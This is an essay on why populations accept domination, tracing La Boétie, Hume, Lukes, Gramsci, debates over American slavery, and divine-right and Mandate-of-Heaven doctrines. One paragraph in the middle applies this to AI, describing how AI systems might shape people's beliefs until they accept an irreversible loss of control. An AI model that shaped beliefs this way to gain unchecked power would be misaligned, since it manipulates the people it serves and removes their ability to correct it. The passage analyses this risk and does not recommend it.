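# How Populations Have Been Brought to Accept Their Own Domination, and What This Suggests About AI

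## What it means for people to accept their own domination

Domination is lasting power over people who cannot check it and whose interests it works against, as in slavery, serfdom, colonial rule and one-party dictatorship. The rulers in such systems were usually a small minority, yet for long stretches the majority worked for them, paid them and fought in their armies without open revolt. Political thinkers have long asked why, and scholars still disagree. Some hold that rulers won over the minds of the ruled, while others think the ruled saw their position clearly enough but had no good way out of it.

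### The few and the many

Étienne de La Boétie, later a judge at Bordeaux and a close friend of Montaigne, wrote the classic statement of this puzzle, the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation 1942), around 1550. His translator, Harry Kurz, dates it to 1548, when La Boétie was about eighteen; the notes to another edition, *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, date it to 1552 or 1553. La Boétie asked how a million people can serve one man who has no power except what they give him. He argued that they are not weaker than he is, and that cowardice alone can't explain it, since two people or ten may fear one man but a thousand cities cannot. His remedy was to stop supplying the tyrant, which would not require striking him down: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

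La Boétie had several explanations for why people keep supplying a tyrant with his power. He put custom first. One generation submits under force, and the next, which has known nothing else, does willingly what its parents did because they had to. Games, feasts and religious trappings keep the people amused and awed. He called a chain of profit "the mainspring and the secret of domination". Five or six favourites stand next to the tyrant, six hundred people profit under them, six thousand under those, and so on until a great many people have something to lose if he falls.

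These explanations are in tension. Someone who obeys out of habit no longer notices their subjection, while someone who obeys for a share of the takings has noticed it and decided that obeying is worthwhile. The remedy is also flawed because it treats a nation as if it had a single will, when a peasant who stops paying on his own still faces the tax collector. La Boétie partly recognized this. He remarked that lovers of freedom under the Ottoman sultan achieved nothing, however many there were, because they did not know of one another.

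Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume turned this puzzle into a general principle. He wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so the governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". He meant three opinions: that the government is useful and about as good as any other that people could easily get, that these rulers have a right to power, and that the present owners have a right to their property. He considered fear, hope of reward and affection secondary. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by himself, so anyone who fears him is really afraid of the others who will obey him.

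Hume argued that governments rest on opinion, which is a narrower claim than the one people often cite him for, that every government needs the consent of its people. He allowed that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", provided that he led his mamelukes, the soldiers he relied on, by their opinion. A ruler's power may also rest on what each person presumes that others think. So a government could rest on opinion, in Hume's sense, while most of the population despised it, as long as the guards believed in it and everyone else supposed that their neighbours did.

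The German sociologist Max Weber gave the belief in a ruler's right to rule its modern name, legitimacy. In *Economy and Society* (1922) he traced it to three grounds: tradition, the charisma of a leader, and legality, meaning that the ruler took office and gives orders according to the rules. He observed that rulers everywhere try to cultivate this belief, but that much obedience does not come from it. People also fake loyalty, obey out of self-interest, or submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative.

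### Five reasons for the same obedience

Legitimation means giving people grounds to think that a ruler has the right to rule. It can be honest, as when an official points to a fair election. Belief management is broader and less innocent. It means shaping what the ruled believe, want or think possible, whether deliberately or through institutions, so that they obey. Acquiescence means going along with a rule without open resistance, whatever the reason. A tax roll records only acquiescence, and many bad arguments about domination come from treating such records as evidence of belief.

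A villager who hands over part of his harvest to a lord may believe that the lord has a right to it. He may be resigned to the payment because he thinks it can't be changed, even if he finds it unjust or has never given it much thought. He may be afraid of what the lord's men will do if he refuses. He may go beyond paying out of fear and pretend to approve, praising the lord aloud. The political scientist James Scott has argued that much apparent consent is pretence of this kind. Or the villager may be keeping a bargain, because the lord protects the village from worse lords and the payment seems bearable.

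A bargain can be worth keeping and still be part of domination, because the lord may have helped ensure that people have no better option. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that such bargains explain most of the stability of capitalism. In his account, wage-earners consent when they act as if they could improve their material condition within the system. He doubted that anyone could sustain a delusion on a mass scale.

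The sociologist Charles Tilly drew up a similar list in 1991, which the political theorist Steven Lukes reprints and discusses in *Power* (2005). Tilly added that people get drawn into a system that exploits them while they pursue something else they value, such as esteem or identity. His last entry was "All of the above", which Lukes thinks is plainly correct. The same person can submit out of fear in one setting and out of resignation or partial belief in others.

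The mixture of states still matters because each leads to different behaviour once circumstances change. Three tests help to distinguish them: what people say where it is safe to speak, how they respond to new information, and what they do when force is removed.

| State | In safe company | On learning something new | When force is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Defends the rule | Doubts it on proof that the rulers lied or failed | Keeps obeying, at least for a while |
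| Resignation | Grumbles and sees no point in more | Shrugs at fresh proof of injustice, stirs at news that others got free | Moves late, usually after others |
| Fear | Condemns the rule | Wants to know how strong the police are | Stops obeying quickly |
| Pretence | Mocks what they praise in public | Wants to know what the neighbours really think | Drops the praise, sometimes overnight |
| Bargain | Discusses the terms | Compares the deal with what others get | Stays while the benefits last |

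Each of the three tests can mislead. Slaves and peasants left few records of what they said among themselves, and an interviewer may seem to them like another official. A believer can dismiss bad news as enemy lies, and a frightened person may show no reaction to it. The removal of force is perhaps the easiest test to misread, because the fall of a regime also brings new rulers, new preachers and new things to gain. People who cheer the fall may have hated the old order for years or may have changed their minds that week. Lukes, who cites the reactions of Czechs when the government loosened control in 1968, calls such evidence instructive but never conclusive. The evidence is much stronger when all three tests agree.

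### Lukes's three dimensions of power

Belief and resignation are the hard ones to explain, because in both the ruled may make no complaint that a researcher could record. Lukes first took up the problem in 1974, during an argument among American political scientists over whether a small elite ran American cities. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven in the 1950s by counting whose proposals won in disputed decisions on urban renewal, schools and party nominations. Different people won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ruled. Lukes calls Dahl's approach the one-dimensional view, in which power means getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, and the evidence for it is an open dispute that one side wins.

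Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that many important fights never start because somebody keeps the issue off the agenda. They described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders made appointments and set up task forces that kept the demands of black residents from becoming a political threat. Counting decisions misses this second dimension of power. But Bachrach and Baratz still wanted evidence of a grievance, even a hidden one. Where a researcher could find none, they presumed that the consensus was real.

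Lukes thought that one group can also exercise power over another by shaping what its members want, so that no grievance forms. They then accept the existing order because they can imagine no alternative, because it looks natural to them, or because they value it as the will of God. If power can work this way, we can't tell from people's silence whether they are dominated.

One objection is that if researchers can treat silence as evidence of power, they can find power anywhere. Nelson Polsby, a colleague of Dahl's, pointed out that for every event, infinitely many other things did not happen, and he saw no good reason to let outsiders choose which of them mattered. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people do not behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and observers cannot tell which from their behaviour.

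Lukes answers that every claim about power includes a claim about what would have happened without it. In an open conflict, that second claim is easy to support because everyone knows what the loser wanted. When there is no open conflict, the researcher has to give independent grounds for thinking that B would have thought or acted differently, and identify the mechanism that stopped him.

His best example is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. When East Chicago acted, it had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party and one dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the city. The company hardly intervened, but its reputation was enough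 to keep the subject from coming up. When activists did press, its executives nodded sympathetically and did nothing. Interviews with political leaders in 51 cities also suggested that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The comparison does both jobs well, partly because the case is easy. Hardly anyone wants to breathe poison if they can have clean air and keep their job. But the comparison is weak evidence that power shapes what people want. Gary had angry activists, and US Steel's reputation kept their grievance from getting anywhere, which is the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz had described. Lukes himself puts the study on the borderline between their view and his own.

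### Real interests and false consciousness

Most cases lack Crenson's advantage. For these, Lukes proposed that a person's real interests are whatever that person would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, and above all free from A's power. Because B makes the choice, A cannot announce what is good for B and impose it. Ted Benton replied in 1981 that an observer still decides, because someone has to judge when B is free enough from A's power and whether a third party has taken A's place. If the imagined conditions are different enough, it is also unclear whether the person choosing is still B. In the 2005 edition, Lukes partly conceded the point. He wrote that there is no single list of real interests, and that what counts as one depends on the explanation the researcher seeks, which the researcher has to justify.

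The same dispute surrounds false consciousness, the Marxist name for beliefs that hide from people that an arrangement works against their interests. In 1923 the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács distinguished the "imputed" consciousness of the working class, meaning the reactions that would suit its position in the economy, from what actual workers thought. Polsby complained that the idea lets an analyst charge a class with false consciousness whenever the class disagrees with him, and Colin Hay mocked the academic who looks down from an ivory tower on people duped by ideology.

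Critics of the term "false consciousness" have a point about the habit of mind behind it, which did real damage when party secretaries adopted it. Lukes keeps the term but narrows it to what he calls the power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation, and presenting things that could be otherwise as facts of nature. This version is much better because evidence can count against each of its claims, namely that a particular belief is false, that rulers or their institutions spread it, and that people are harmed by acting on it. It works less well for values. A researcher can show that a servant is wrong to think rebellion will bring a drought, but can't point to a similar mistake in a servant who thinks obedience is noble.

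### Gaventa's Appalachian valley

John Gaventa made the best-known attempt to prove that the powerful had shaped people's wants in a real place. *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is a study of the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky, where a British-owned company had bought most of the land in the late nineteenth century. Gaventa wanted to know why people with so much to complain about had so rarely challenged the owners. He followed the community through time, studying how people had come to stay quiet, how the powerful and the powerless dealt with each other while the quiet lasted, and what people did whenever the balance of power shifted.

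In Gaventa's account, owners and local authorities broke early resistance with force and economic pressure, and kept control of the courts, the jobs and the houses. After enough defeats people stopped trying, and what began as a sensible response to bad odds became a belief that this was simply how things were in the valley. Each dimension of power reinforced the others. People who do not act learn little about what action could achieve, and their silence makes it easier to keep issues off the agenda. Gaventa found the same pattern in the miners' union, where local miners stood by the president, Tony Boyle, when a reformer ran against him in 1969. In the 1970s, as community groups began to organise, residents started to complain about the land and its owners.

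This evidence supports Lukes better than Crenson's does, because Gaventa could watch the same people, or their children, under different conditions. But the miners' loyalty to Boyle might have come from fear, or from the pensions their union controlled. Scott, usually a sceptic, conceded that the book supports both a strong claim, that the powerless accept their position as just, and a weaker one, that they think it unchangeable. The weaker claim seems safer, because people who speak up as soon as it looks useful were probably resigned rather than convinced. A long run of defeats would produce that resignation without any propaganda.

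People now turn to AI systems for information, advice and conversation, and those systems, or the companies and governments that run them, might gain power that nobody else can check. AI-shaped acquiescence means people accepting a loss of control to AI systems, or to those who run them, because AI has shaped what they believe or want. Someone who accepts the same loss out of fear, or because the service is good, has acquiesced for a different reason, but the three tests still apply. The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can reverse a loss of control, and it may come before any visible harm. La Boétie's tyrant needed people to obey him every day, but acquiescence to AI might only have to last until the point of no return.

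## Hegemony: rule by leadership and consent

Lukes's idea that one group can rule another by shaping what its members want goes back to Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), a Sardinian journalist who became general secretary of the Italian Communist Party. Gramsci had a practical reason to ask why people accept being ruled. In 1919 and 1920, workers in Turin occupied their factories, and he saw the occupations as the beginnings of a workers' state. They failed, and by late 1922 Mussolini was in office. His regime arrested Gramsci in 1926. In prison Gramsci wrote some three thousand pages of notes, many of them about how ruling classes survive crises that should have ended their rule.

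Gramsci wrote under censorship and never put his notes in a final order. The historian Perry Anderson adds in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci* (1976) that Gramsci had to work out new ideas in an old vocabulary. Readers have therefore drawn "multiple and incompatible interpretations" from the notebooks, and any step-by-step account of them is partly a reconstruction.

### Gramsci's account

Hegemony is Gramsci's term for rule by a leading class that wins consent through culture and concessions and keeps force in reserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he combined two existing uses of the word. Russian Marxists had used it for the working class's leadership of its allies, and Italian writers for the gradual building of consent to a new national state. In the notes collected in the *Gramsci Reader*, he distinguishes domination, by which he means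 command backed by force, from "intellectual and moral leadership". A group dominates its opponents and leads its allies. It has to lead before it can take power and keep leading afterwards.

Gramsci's main example was the unification of Italy. The Moderates around Cavour were landowners, businessmen and estate managers, and their rivals in the Action Party followed Mazzini and Garibaldi. The Moderates drew in educated Italians of every rank, partly by providing jobs they needed in schools and administration. After unification they went on absorbing the opposition's leaders. Gramsci compared this to a beheading, because a movement can do little once its leaders have changed sides. The Action Party might have resisted by taking up the peasants' demand for land, but it was afraid to. So the consent that mattered most in this example came from a fairly small group of educated people.

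His essay *The Intellectuals* (1949) sketches a wider picture for modern states, dividing a country's institutions into two levels. Civil society consists of the bodies commonly called private, such as churches, newspapers and associations, and the dominant group exercises hegemony there. Political society, or the state in the narrow sense, gives orders and enforces them. Most people give the dominant group "spontaneous" consent (the quotation marks are his) because its place in the economy brings it prestige and confidence. The police and courts discipline those who withhold consent and stand ready for a crisis in which everyone else withdraws it. He summed up the arrangement as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion".

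Gramsci also wrote that civil society and the state are in reality one and the same, and that the distinction between them is only a tool of analysis. The philosopher Giuliano Guzzone, in *Ethical or Cultural State* (2025), reads Gramsci as treating the state's own work of education and the many private efforts that serve the same end as both united and distinct. This overlap makes it harder to find evidence of consent. A compulsory school teaches and compels at the same time, so a full classroom can't show that parents believe what the teacher says.

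Gramsci called the people who do the persuading intellectuals, and he included managers, engineers and civil servants along with writers. Each major class produces its own "organic" intellectuals, who give it a sense of its identity and aims. Capitalists, for instance, bring with them industrial technicians, economists and the organisers of a new legal system. "Traditional" intellectuals, such as the clergy, survive from an earlier order and think of themselves as independent. A class rising to power tries to win them over, and succeeds faster if it already has intellectuals of its own. Many priests and lawyers came from peasant families, but in Gramsci's view they became the intellectuals of other classes, which left the peasantry with few people to turn its complaints into a programme.

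These intellectuals work on common sense, which for Gramsci meant the jumble of religion, folklore, proverbs and scraps of science that people absorb from the parish, the village and their elders. It is inconsistent and tends towards resignation. Gramsci noticed that when ordinary people speak of "being philosophical" about something, they partly mean putting up with it. But he also took the phrase as a call to think before acting, and he wanted socialists to build on this "good sense" instead of discarding popular beliefs.

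Common sense can contain two views of the world at once. Gramsci argued that a subordinate group may have an outlook of its own that appears only briefly and occasionally, when its members act together. In normal times they profess an outlook borrowed from another group and believe that they are following it. He thought self-deception could explain this gap between what people say and what they do in a few individuals, but that in a great mass of people the cause must lie in their subordination. A worker might tell a visitor that the owner has earned his profits, strike with his workmates the next morning, and be sincere both times.

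Gramsci's account describes something familiar well, but as a theory it is too easy to confirm, because it fits both workers who stay quiet and workers who strike. Like Lukes, Gramsci needs independent grounds for thinking that workers would resist more often without hegemony.

Gramsci thought that a leading group wins consent through material concessions as well as ideas. It has to take account of the interests of those it leads and make real economic sacrifices for them, though these "cannot touch the essential", which is its control of the economy. The Jacobins of the French Revolution won the peasants' support for a revolution led by the middle class by breaking up great estates into smallholdings. But they also held down wages and restricted the Paris workers' right to assemble, and the workers' anger helped to bring them down. Gramsci's "consent" covers bargains like the one with the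 peasants as well as belief and resignation, so examples of it are easy to find.

He is more specific about how hegemony fails. A ruling class loses its authority when it fails in a great undertaking for which it demanded sacrifices, such as a war, or when large groups who had been passive suddenly start making demands. Often it recovers, because it has trained people who can change leaders and programmes faster than its opponents can organise. If neither side is strong enough to win, a charismatic leader may step in. A class that no longer moves society forward loses its appeal and relies more and more on the police.

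Gramsci based his strategy on these ideas and explained it by analogy with the First World War. An artillery barrage could seem to destroy the enemy's defences when it had destroyed only the outer line, and the advancing troops would run into a second line that still worked. In *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, he says that economic crises have the same limited effect on advanced states. In Russia in 1917, civil society was weak, so revolutionaries who seized the state had won nearly everything. In western Europe, they would still have faced a strong network of institutions behind the state. Gramsci still wanted revolution, but he called for a "war of position", a long contest for influence inside those institutions, before any seizure of power.

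Gramsci applied the idea of hegemony to modern states and expressly left out colonies, where he thought older forms of rule persisted. The historian Ranajit Guha later described British India as dominance without hegemony. This limit also matters for slavery, the case on which historians have tested the theory most fiercely.

### Did the ruled ever hold the ruling ideas?

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner thought that Gramsci's successors were wrong about which class believed the ruling ideas. They rejected what they called the dominant ideology thesis, the claim that rulers benefit from a dominant set of beliefs which the lower classes absorb and which makes them politically quiet. Abercrombie and Turner (1978) had already argued that the evidence suggested the dominant class were the real believers. Two years later, *The Dominant Ideology Thesis*, by all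 three, examined three periods to prove this.

Under feudalism, they argued, religion helped the landowners but did not win over the peasants. Catholic teaching on the family regulated the inheritance of land, and an aristocracy that lives from land needs clear rules about who inherits. In early nineteenth-century Britain, a new middle-class outlook, which they traced to the philosophical radicals, destroyed older justifications of authority based on tradition and natural law but left working-class culture largely untouched. In both periods the rulers had fairly coherent ideas but poor means of spreading them.

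After the Second World War, Britain had far better means of spreading ideas, but the dominant class no longer had a consistent set of ideas to spread. Welfare policy, state intervention and legal rights for employees conflicted with older beliefs about property and the market, and members of the business class disagreed with one another. The three sociologists concluded that late capitalism runs largely without an ideology, and that workers go to work because they have to earn a living, which Marx called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations.

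The argument fits Hume's remark about the sultan and his soldiers. Beliefs that hold a ruling group together may matter more to its survival than beliefs that spread to the people it rules. The evidence is strongest for nineteenth-century Britain, where workers left a record of thinking for themselves. It is much thinner for medieval peasants, most of whom could not write. Showing that they were bad Catholics by a bishop's standards would not show what they thought about rent.

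Göran Therborn, a Swedish sociologist who had published his own book on ideology in the same year, reviewed the work in New Left Review. He agreed with much of it. Both books held that people's belief in their rulers' right to rule did little to keep existing orders going, and both stressed constraint. But he thought that the three had invented their opponent. They defined the thesis partly by naming Gramsci, Habermas and Althusser and partly by listing claims of their own, then refuted those claims without showing that the thinkers they named held them. They excused Marx and Engels because the two had allowed for struggle over ideas, but Althusser had allowed for it as well.

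The same defence works for Gramsci. He expected workers to have ideas of their own, so the discovery of an independent working-class culture does not refute his theory, only a cruder one in which the lower classes accept a doctrine in full.

Therborn also objected to the book's closing suggestion that scholars had said too much about ideology. In *The Ideology of Power and the Power of Ideology* (1980), he distinguished beliefs about what exists, what is good, and what is possible. The "dull compulsion" argument is weakest on the last kind. Economic pressure explains why individuals work, but it explains much less well why they do not organize. A worker who needs wages has to go to work whatever he believes, but whether he joins a union or votes for a party that would change the terms of his employment depends on what he thinks doing so can achieve.

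### Slavery in the American South: Elkins and Genovese

Consent seems least likely under slavery, since owners could whip, sell and chain the people who worked for them. Historians have argued since the 1950s about why large revolts were rarer in the American South than in the Caribbean or Brazil.

Stanley Elkins gave the most extreme answer in *Slavery* (1959). He argued that American slavery had really produced people like "Sambo", the stock figure of Southern writing who was docile, childish and attached to his master. In Latin America, he thought, the church and the crown gave slaves some standing outside their master's control, while the American plantation was a closed world in which only the master mattered. Elkins compared it with the Nazi concentration camps, where, according to some survivors, prisoners became childlike and imitated the guards.

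If he was right, slaveholders did not need hegemony, because total power had broken slaves' capacity to object. But his evidence was an analogy and a portrait drawn largely by the owners. A master would have written the same description of a slave who only played the fool in front of him. Historians in the 1970s attacked the claim that slaves had no world of their own. As The New York Review of Books describes the debate, John Blassingame found a distinctive culture in the slave quarters, and Herbert Gutman found close families. Their work can't show that slavery broke nobody, but it does show that many slaves had company in which they could hear opinions other than the master's.

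Eugene Genovese, a Marxist, offered a theory that gave the slaves' own actions a much larger role. According to Gary Levi's *Genovese, Slavery and Capitalism* (2026), Genovese's teacher Hans Rosenberg had suggested he study the slaveholders, as the nearest thing to a laboratory for seeing how a ruling class rules. This led to *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), which applied Gramsci's ideas to the plantation.

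Genovese's central idea is paternalism, which the historian Walter Johnson sets out and then attacks in *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five*. Between 1831 and 1861, under pressure from the antislavery movement, a group of slaveholders tried to make slavery both more humane and more secure. They denounced cruelty, called feeding and clothing their slaves a duty, and described a single "family black and white". Genovese thought they meant it. Many owners felt betrayed when slaves left at the end of the Civil War, and he took this as proof that they had needed their slaves' gratitude to think well of themselves.

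Paternalism also gave slaves grounds for making demands. If the master owed them food, rest and decent treatment, they could hold him to it, and Genovese argued that they forced owners to recognise their humanity in this way. But this meant that they fought over how a particular master behaved. A slave who slowed down, faked illness or even killed an overseer was responding to a wrong on one plantation, and slavery itself remained in place. Genovese claimed that such acts even strengthened slavery, because they used up anger that might otherwise have led to revolt.

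Critics have often accused Genovese of saying that slaves accepted slavery, quoting his line that the practical question was "not whether slavery itself was an improper relation but how to survive it". Levi replies that Genovese was discussing a group of former slaves who explained how they had told good owners from bad ones, and that his conclusion treats accommodation and resistance as two sides of a single process. The correction is fair, and it changes what the theory claims. People who accept "what could not be avoided", as Genovese puts it there, are resigned but have not come to think that their owners have a right to them.

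### The answer from force

Johnson first attacks the evidence for paternalism. He says it comes mostly from slaveholders' boasts about governing by the threat of sale instead of the whip, their grief over slaves who had just died, and their complaints about those who left at the end of the war. White people wrote or said nearly all of it to one another, and he suggests that paternalism was often a pose that slaveholders struck for other slaveholders. Such letters can show how owners wanted to see themselves and be seen, but not what the slaves thought of paternalism. If paternalism mainly influenced the owners, the American South looks like another case that supports Abercrombie and his colleagues, in which shared beliefs united the ruling class but it failed to pass them on to the people it ruled.

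An 1838 letter shows how a slave owner's kindness could also be a form of force. The writer was proud of managing without the whip, but he told his slaves that "I should sell them if they do not conduct themselves as I wish". In *Soul by Soul*, his book on the New Orleans slave market, Johnson estimated that of the roughly two-thirds of a million sales across state lines, a quarter broke up a first marriage and half broke up a nuclear family. An owner might have rarely used the whip simply because he had a more frightening threat.

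Many owners did use the whip, though counts of whippings are easy to misread. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman took the 160 whippings that a Louisiana planter, Bennet Barrow, recorded in his diary over two years and reported them as 0.7 per hand per year, which sounds modest. Gutman replied that the same figure meant a whipping every four or five days. His count suits the question better, because a whipping helps control everyone who sees or hears of it as well as the victim. Barrow was only one planter, however, so his diary shows how terror could work on a plantation but is weak evidence about the average one.

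Force also reached beyond the plantation. White patrols rode the roads at night, demanded passes and searched cabins. Enslaved people still fled often. John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimate in *Runaway Slaves* (1999) that more than 50,000 people a year ran away late in the period. That figure is an extrapolation, and most runaways stayed nearby and were back within weeks, but it is hard to reconcile with general contentment. We cannot infer from it what those who stayed believed, since leaving often meant abandoning a spouse or children.

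Historians disagree about what the record of slave revolts shows. Herbert Aptheker counted about 250 revolts and conspiracies in *American Negro Slave Revolts* (1943), though some of the plots may have existed only in the fears of white people. Genovese answered that the best-known American cases, led by Gabriel in 1800, Denmark Vesey in 1822 and Nat Turner in 1831, were small compared with those of the Caribbean and South America. Johnson concedes that this may be so, but objects to the inference that American slaves accepted their masters' rule. White people made up a larger share of the population in the South than in those regions, slaves lived in smaller and more scattered groups, and the Constitution committed the United States to putting down domestic insurrections. Slaves who understood this had good reason not to rise, whatever they thought of their masters.

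Genovese knew these facts and had written about the conditions that made revolt more likely elsewhere. His opponents have the simpler explanation, since the balance of force predicts few revolts even without paternalism. Johnson also rejects the idea that small acts of defiance used up the energy for larger ones. He argues that slaves learned through small acts whom they could trust with a dangerous plan. Neither man can prove his point from the number of revolts alone, because both theories predict few.

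Few historians would now use Genovese's concept of paternalism, which *Profits Versus Paternalism* calls "empirically suspect". His critics have shown that force was everywhere and was enough to explain the lack of large uprisings. They have not shown that owners' promises had no effect, and slaves who bargained over rations, garden plots or Sunday rest were using those promises. The Civil War was a better test because it shifted the balance of force, and hundreds of thousands of slaves left for the Union lines.

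## Divine right and the Mandate of Heaven

Southern slaveholders who described themselves as fathers to their slaves were using an argument that kings had used before them. Kings claimed that God had appointed them fathers of their people, and that they needed their subjects' consent no more than a father needs his children's. Religion makes such a claim much stronger, because disloyalty becomes a sin even when no official sees it, and the punishment may continue after death. Resisting also means defying God or, as in caste, where people are born into their rank, the order of the world.

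This sanction could be unconditional or conditional. Defenders of the divine right of kings in early modern Europe held that subjects must not resist a king even if he ruled badly. Chinese emperors claimed a mandate that Heaven could withdraw from a bad ruler. Two English kings whose clergy preached the unconditional version lost their thrones within forty years of each other, even though that version looks safer for the ruler.

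### The divine right of kings

James VI of Scotland, who became James I of England in 1603, had personal reasons to want a doctrine of divine right. Scottish nobles had forced his mother, Mary, to abdicate when he was a year old, and his tutor, George Buchanan, defended them by arguing that kings get their power from the people. In *The True Law of Free Monarchies* (1598), James replied that a king has duties to his people but answers for them only to God. He relied on the First Book of Samuel, where the prophet warns the Israelites that a king will take their sons, fields and vineyards, and they ask for one anyway. If God sends a tyrant, James argued, it is to punish the people's sins, and all they may do is pray, be patient and live better lives.

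If a ruler's authority rests on a bargain with his subjects, heavy taxes and lost wars count against him. James treated them as evidence of his subjects' guilt. He also had reason to worry about the pope, because Pius V had declared Elizabeth I deposed in 1570 and released her subjects from their oaths to her. If kings got their authority directly from God, no priest, including the pope, could take it away.

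Sir Robert Filmer, a Kentish landowner, traced the divine right of kings to Adam. In *Patriarcha*, written before the Civil War but published only in 1680, he argued that God gave Adam a father's power over his descendants and that kings now hold that power. On this view, nobody had ever been born free, and no free people had ever made a contract with a ruler. John Locke answered in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that even if Adam had such power, nobody could say who his heir was. Filmer had allowed that God sometimes lets a usurper take over this fatherly power. That avoids the need to identify Adam's heir, but it means that subjects owe obedience to anyone who succeeds in seizing power.

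Few subjects read either man. They heard the doctrine in church, where the law fined people who stayed away. From 1547, clergy without a licence to preach had to read from an official book of sermons, one of which was on obedience. After a rising in the north in 1569, the Church of England added the much longer *Homily against Disobedience and Wilful Rebellion*, which said that "a rebel is worse than the worst prince". In 1627, while Charles I was collecting a forced loan without Parliament's approval, the royal chaplain Roger Maynwaring preached that people who refused to pay were risking damnation. Parliament impeached him, but Charles pardoned him and later made him a bishop. In 1640 the Church ordered its clergy to read out an explanation of royal power four times a year. The authorities worked hard to make people believe the doctrine, but they preached it hardest when they feared resistance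 or needed money, which suggests they doubted that their efforts had succeeded.

### The royal touch

The best evidence that ordinary people thought kings were sacred is the number who sought a royal cure for scrofula, a tuberculous swelling of the glands in the neck. The English and French believed that their kings could heal it by touch. In *The Royal Touch* (1924), the historian Marc Bloch used royal account books to count the people who came. Edward I touched 1,736 people in one year around 1290, and Louis XVI touched about 2,400 after his coronation in 1775. According to tallies that the surgeon John Browne printed in 1684, Charles II touched more than 90,000 people in total, in a country of about five million.

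Bloch explained the cures without accusing anyone of fraud. Scrofula often improves by itself for a while, and nobody expected the king's touch to work at once, so people could credit him with any later recovery. They blamed failures on weak faith or a mistaken diagnosis. In Bloch's account, people believed in the miracle mainly because they expected one.

The English sick had another reason to come, since each received a gold coin to wear around the neck. They had to bring a certificate from their parish that the king had not touched them before, presumably because some came back for the gold. But the coin was a modest reward for a long journey while ill, so many who came must have hoped to be cured.

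This hope of healing did not make people politically obedient. Parliament had defeated Charles I in the Civil War and was holding him prisoner in 1647, yet so many people still came to him to be healed that the House of Commons asked a committee to draft a declaration against the superstition. William III later refused to touch the sick, and Queen Anne revived the practice. George I ended it for good after 1714, and the Hanoverian kings kept the throne without it.

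### 1649 and 1688

At his trial in January 1649, Charles I refused to plead because, he said, no court on earth could try a king. His enemies also relied on scripture, calling him a "man of blood" and citing the Old Testament rule that only the killer's blood can cleanse a land of the blood he has shed. But they were a small group, and the army had already kept the members most likely to make terms with him out of the Commons. After the execution, *Eikon Basilike*, a book of prayers and reflections published under the king's name, went through about 35 English editions within a year. The execution shows that belief in divine right could not stop an organised army that believed something else, but it is poor evidence that most people had given up the doctrine.

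The Revolution of 1688 is a better test because it shows what the doctrine's own preachers did. In 1683 Oxford University condemned as damnable the idea that subjects may resist a tyrant, and burned books that taught it. Four years later James II, a Catholic, tried to impose his own choice of president on Oxford's Magdalen College, and the fellows refused. In 1688 he ordered the clergy to read from their pulpits a declaration suspending the laws against Catholics and Protestant dissenters. Seven bishops petitioned against the order, most of the clergy ignored it, and a jury acquitted the bishops of seditious libel. When William of Orange landed that November, many of James's officers deserted, and James fled to France.

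The clergy had always allowed an exception to royal authority, which they called passive obedience. A subject had to refuse any command that broke God's law, then accept the punishment without resisting. The clergy were used to deciding which commands broke God's law, so the Church controlled a condition on a sanction that looked unconditional to the monarch.

Afterwards, the clergy had to swear allegiance to William and Mary. The Archbishop of Canterbury, several bishops and about 400 other clergymen refused because they had already sworn to James, and they lost their posts. Thousands of others took the oath, many on the grounds that God's providence had given William the crown. Those who refused clearly believed what they had preached. The rest may have believed it too, but in a version that, like Filmer's, could justify whoever won.

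### A mandate that Heaven could withdraw

The Chinese doctrine began as a justification for conquest. Around 1046 BCE the Zhou, a people from the west, overthrew the Shang dynasty and had to explain to the Shang nobility why they should serve new rulers. An address to former Shang officers in the *Book of Documents* argues that Heaven ended the Shang because their last king ruled badly, just as it had earlier used the Shang to end the Xia. Early Zhou bronze inscriptions make a similar claim, so later writers did not simply invent it. The same argument could also be used against the Zhou, and one of their own ritual songs warns that Heaven's mandate is not constant.

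A king asked the fourth-century BCE philosopher Mencius whether a minister may kill his ruler, as the founder of the Zhou had done. Mencius answered that a man who destroys humaneness and righteousness is a mere fellow, so killing him is not killing a ruler. He let ministers of the royal family depose a king who ignored repeated warnings, but told other ministers to resign. He also taught that Heaven sees through the eyes of the people, but ordinary people appear in his text mostly as witnesses, whose welcome for a new ruler shows that Heaven has chosen him. *Eclipses and the Memory of Revolutions* (Miao, Ponticelli and Shao, 2023) interprets Mencius as giving the people a right to overthrow a ruler whom Heaven has abandoned, but his position was more guarded than that. Even so, it was too much for Zhu Yuanzhang, a peasant who had come to power through rebellion and founded the Ming dynasty.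 In 1394 his scholars cut 85 passages from Mencius.

People read droughts, earthquakes and, above all, solar eclipses as signs of Heaven's opinion of the emperor. Miao and colleagues describe how emperors responded to eclipses by publicly confessing their faults, a practice that began with Emperor Wen of the Han dynasty. Emperors also cut local taxes, pardoned minor offenders or let more candidates pass the civil service examinations. Because the mandate was conditional, a frightened court had a reason to treat its subjects better.

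But people also inferred Heaven's verdict from events. A rebel who won was taken to have received the mandate and one who lost was not, so no outcome could count against the theory. According to a proverb, the winner becomes a king and the loser a bandit. The theory also protected the monarchy while leaving individual emperors open to overthrow. Rebels who invoked the mandate wanted to found a new dynasty, much as the slaves Genovese described fought over how a master behaved and left slavery in place. Emperors kept claiming the mandate until 1912, almost three thousand years after the Zhou conquest. The conditional mandate was far better at preserving a form of rule than unconditional divine right.

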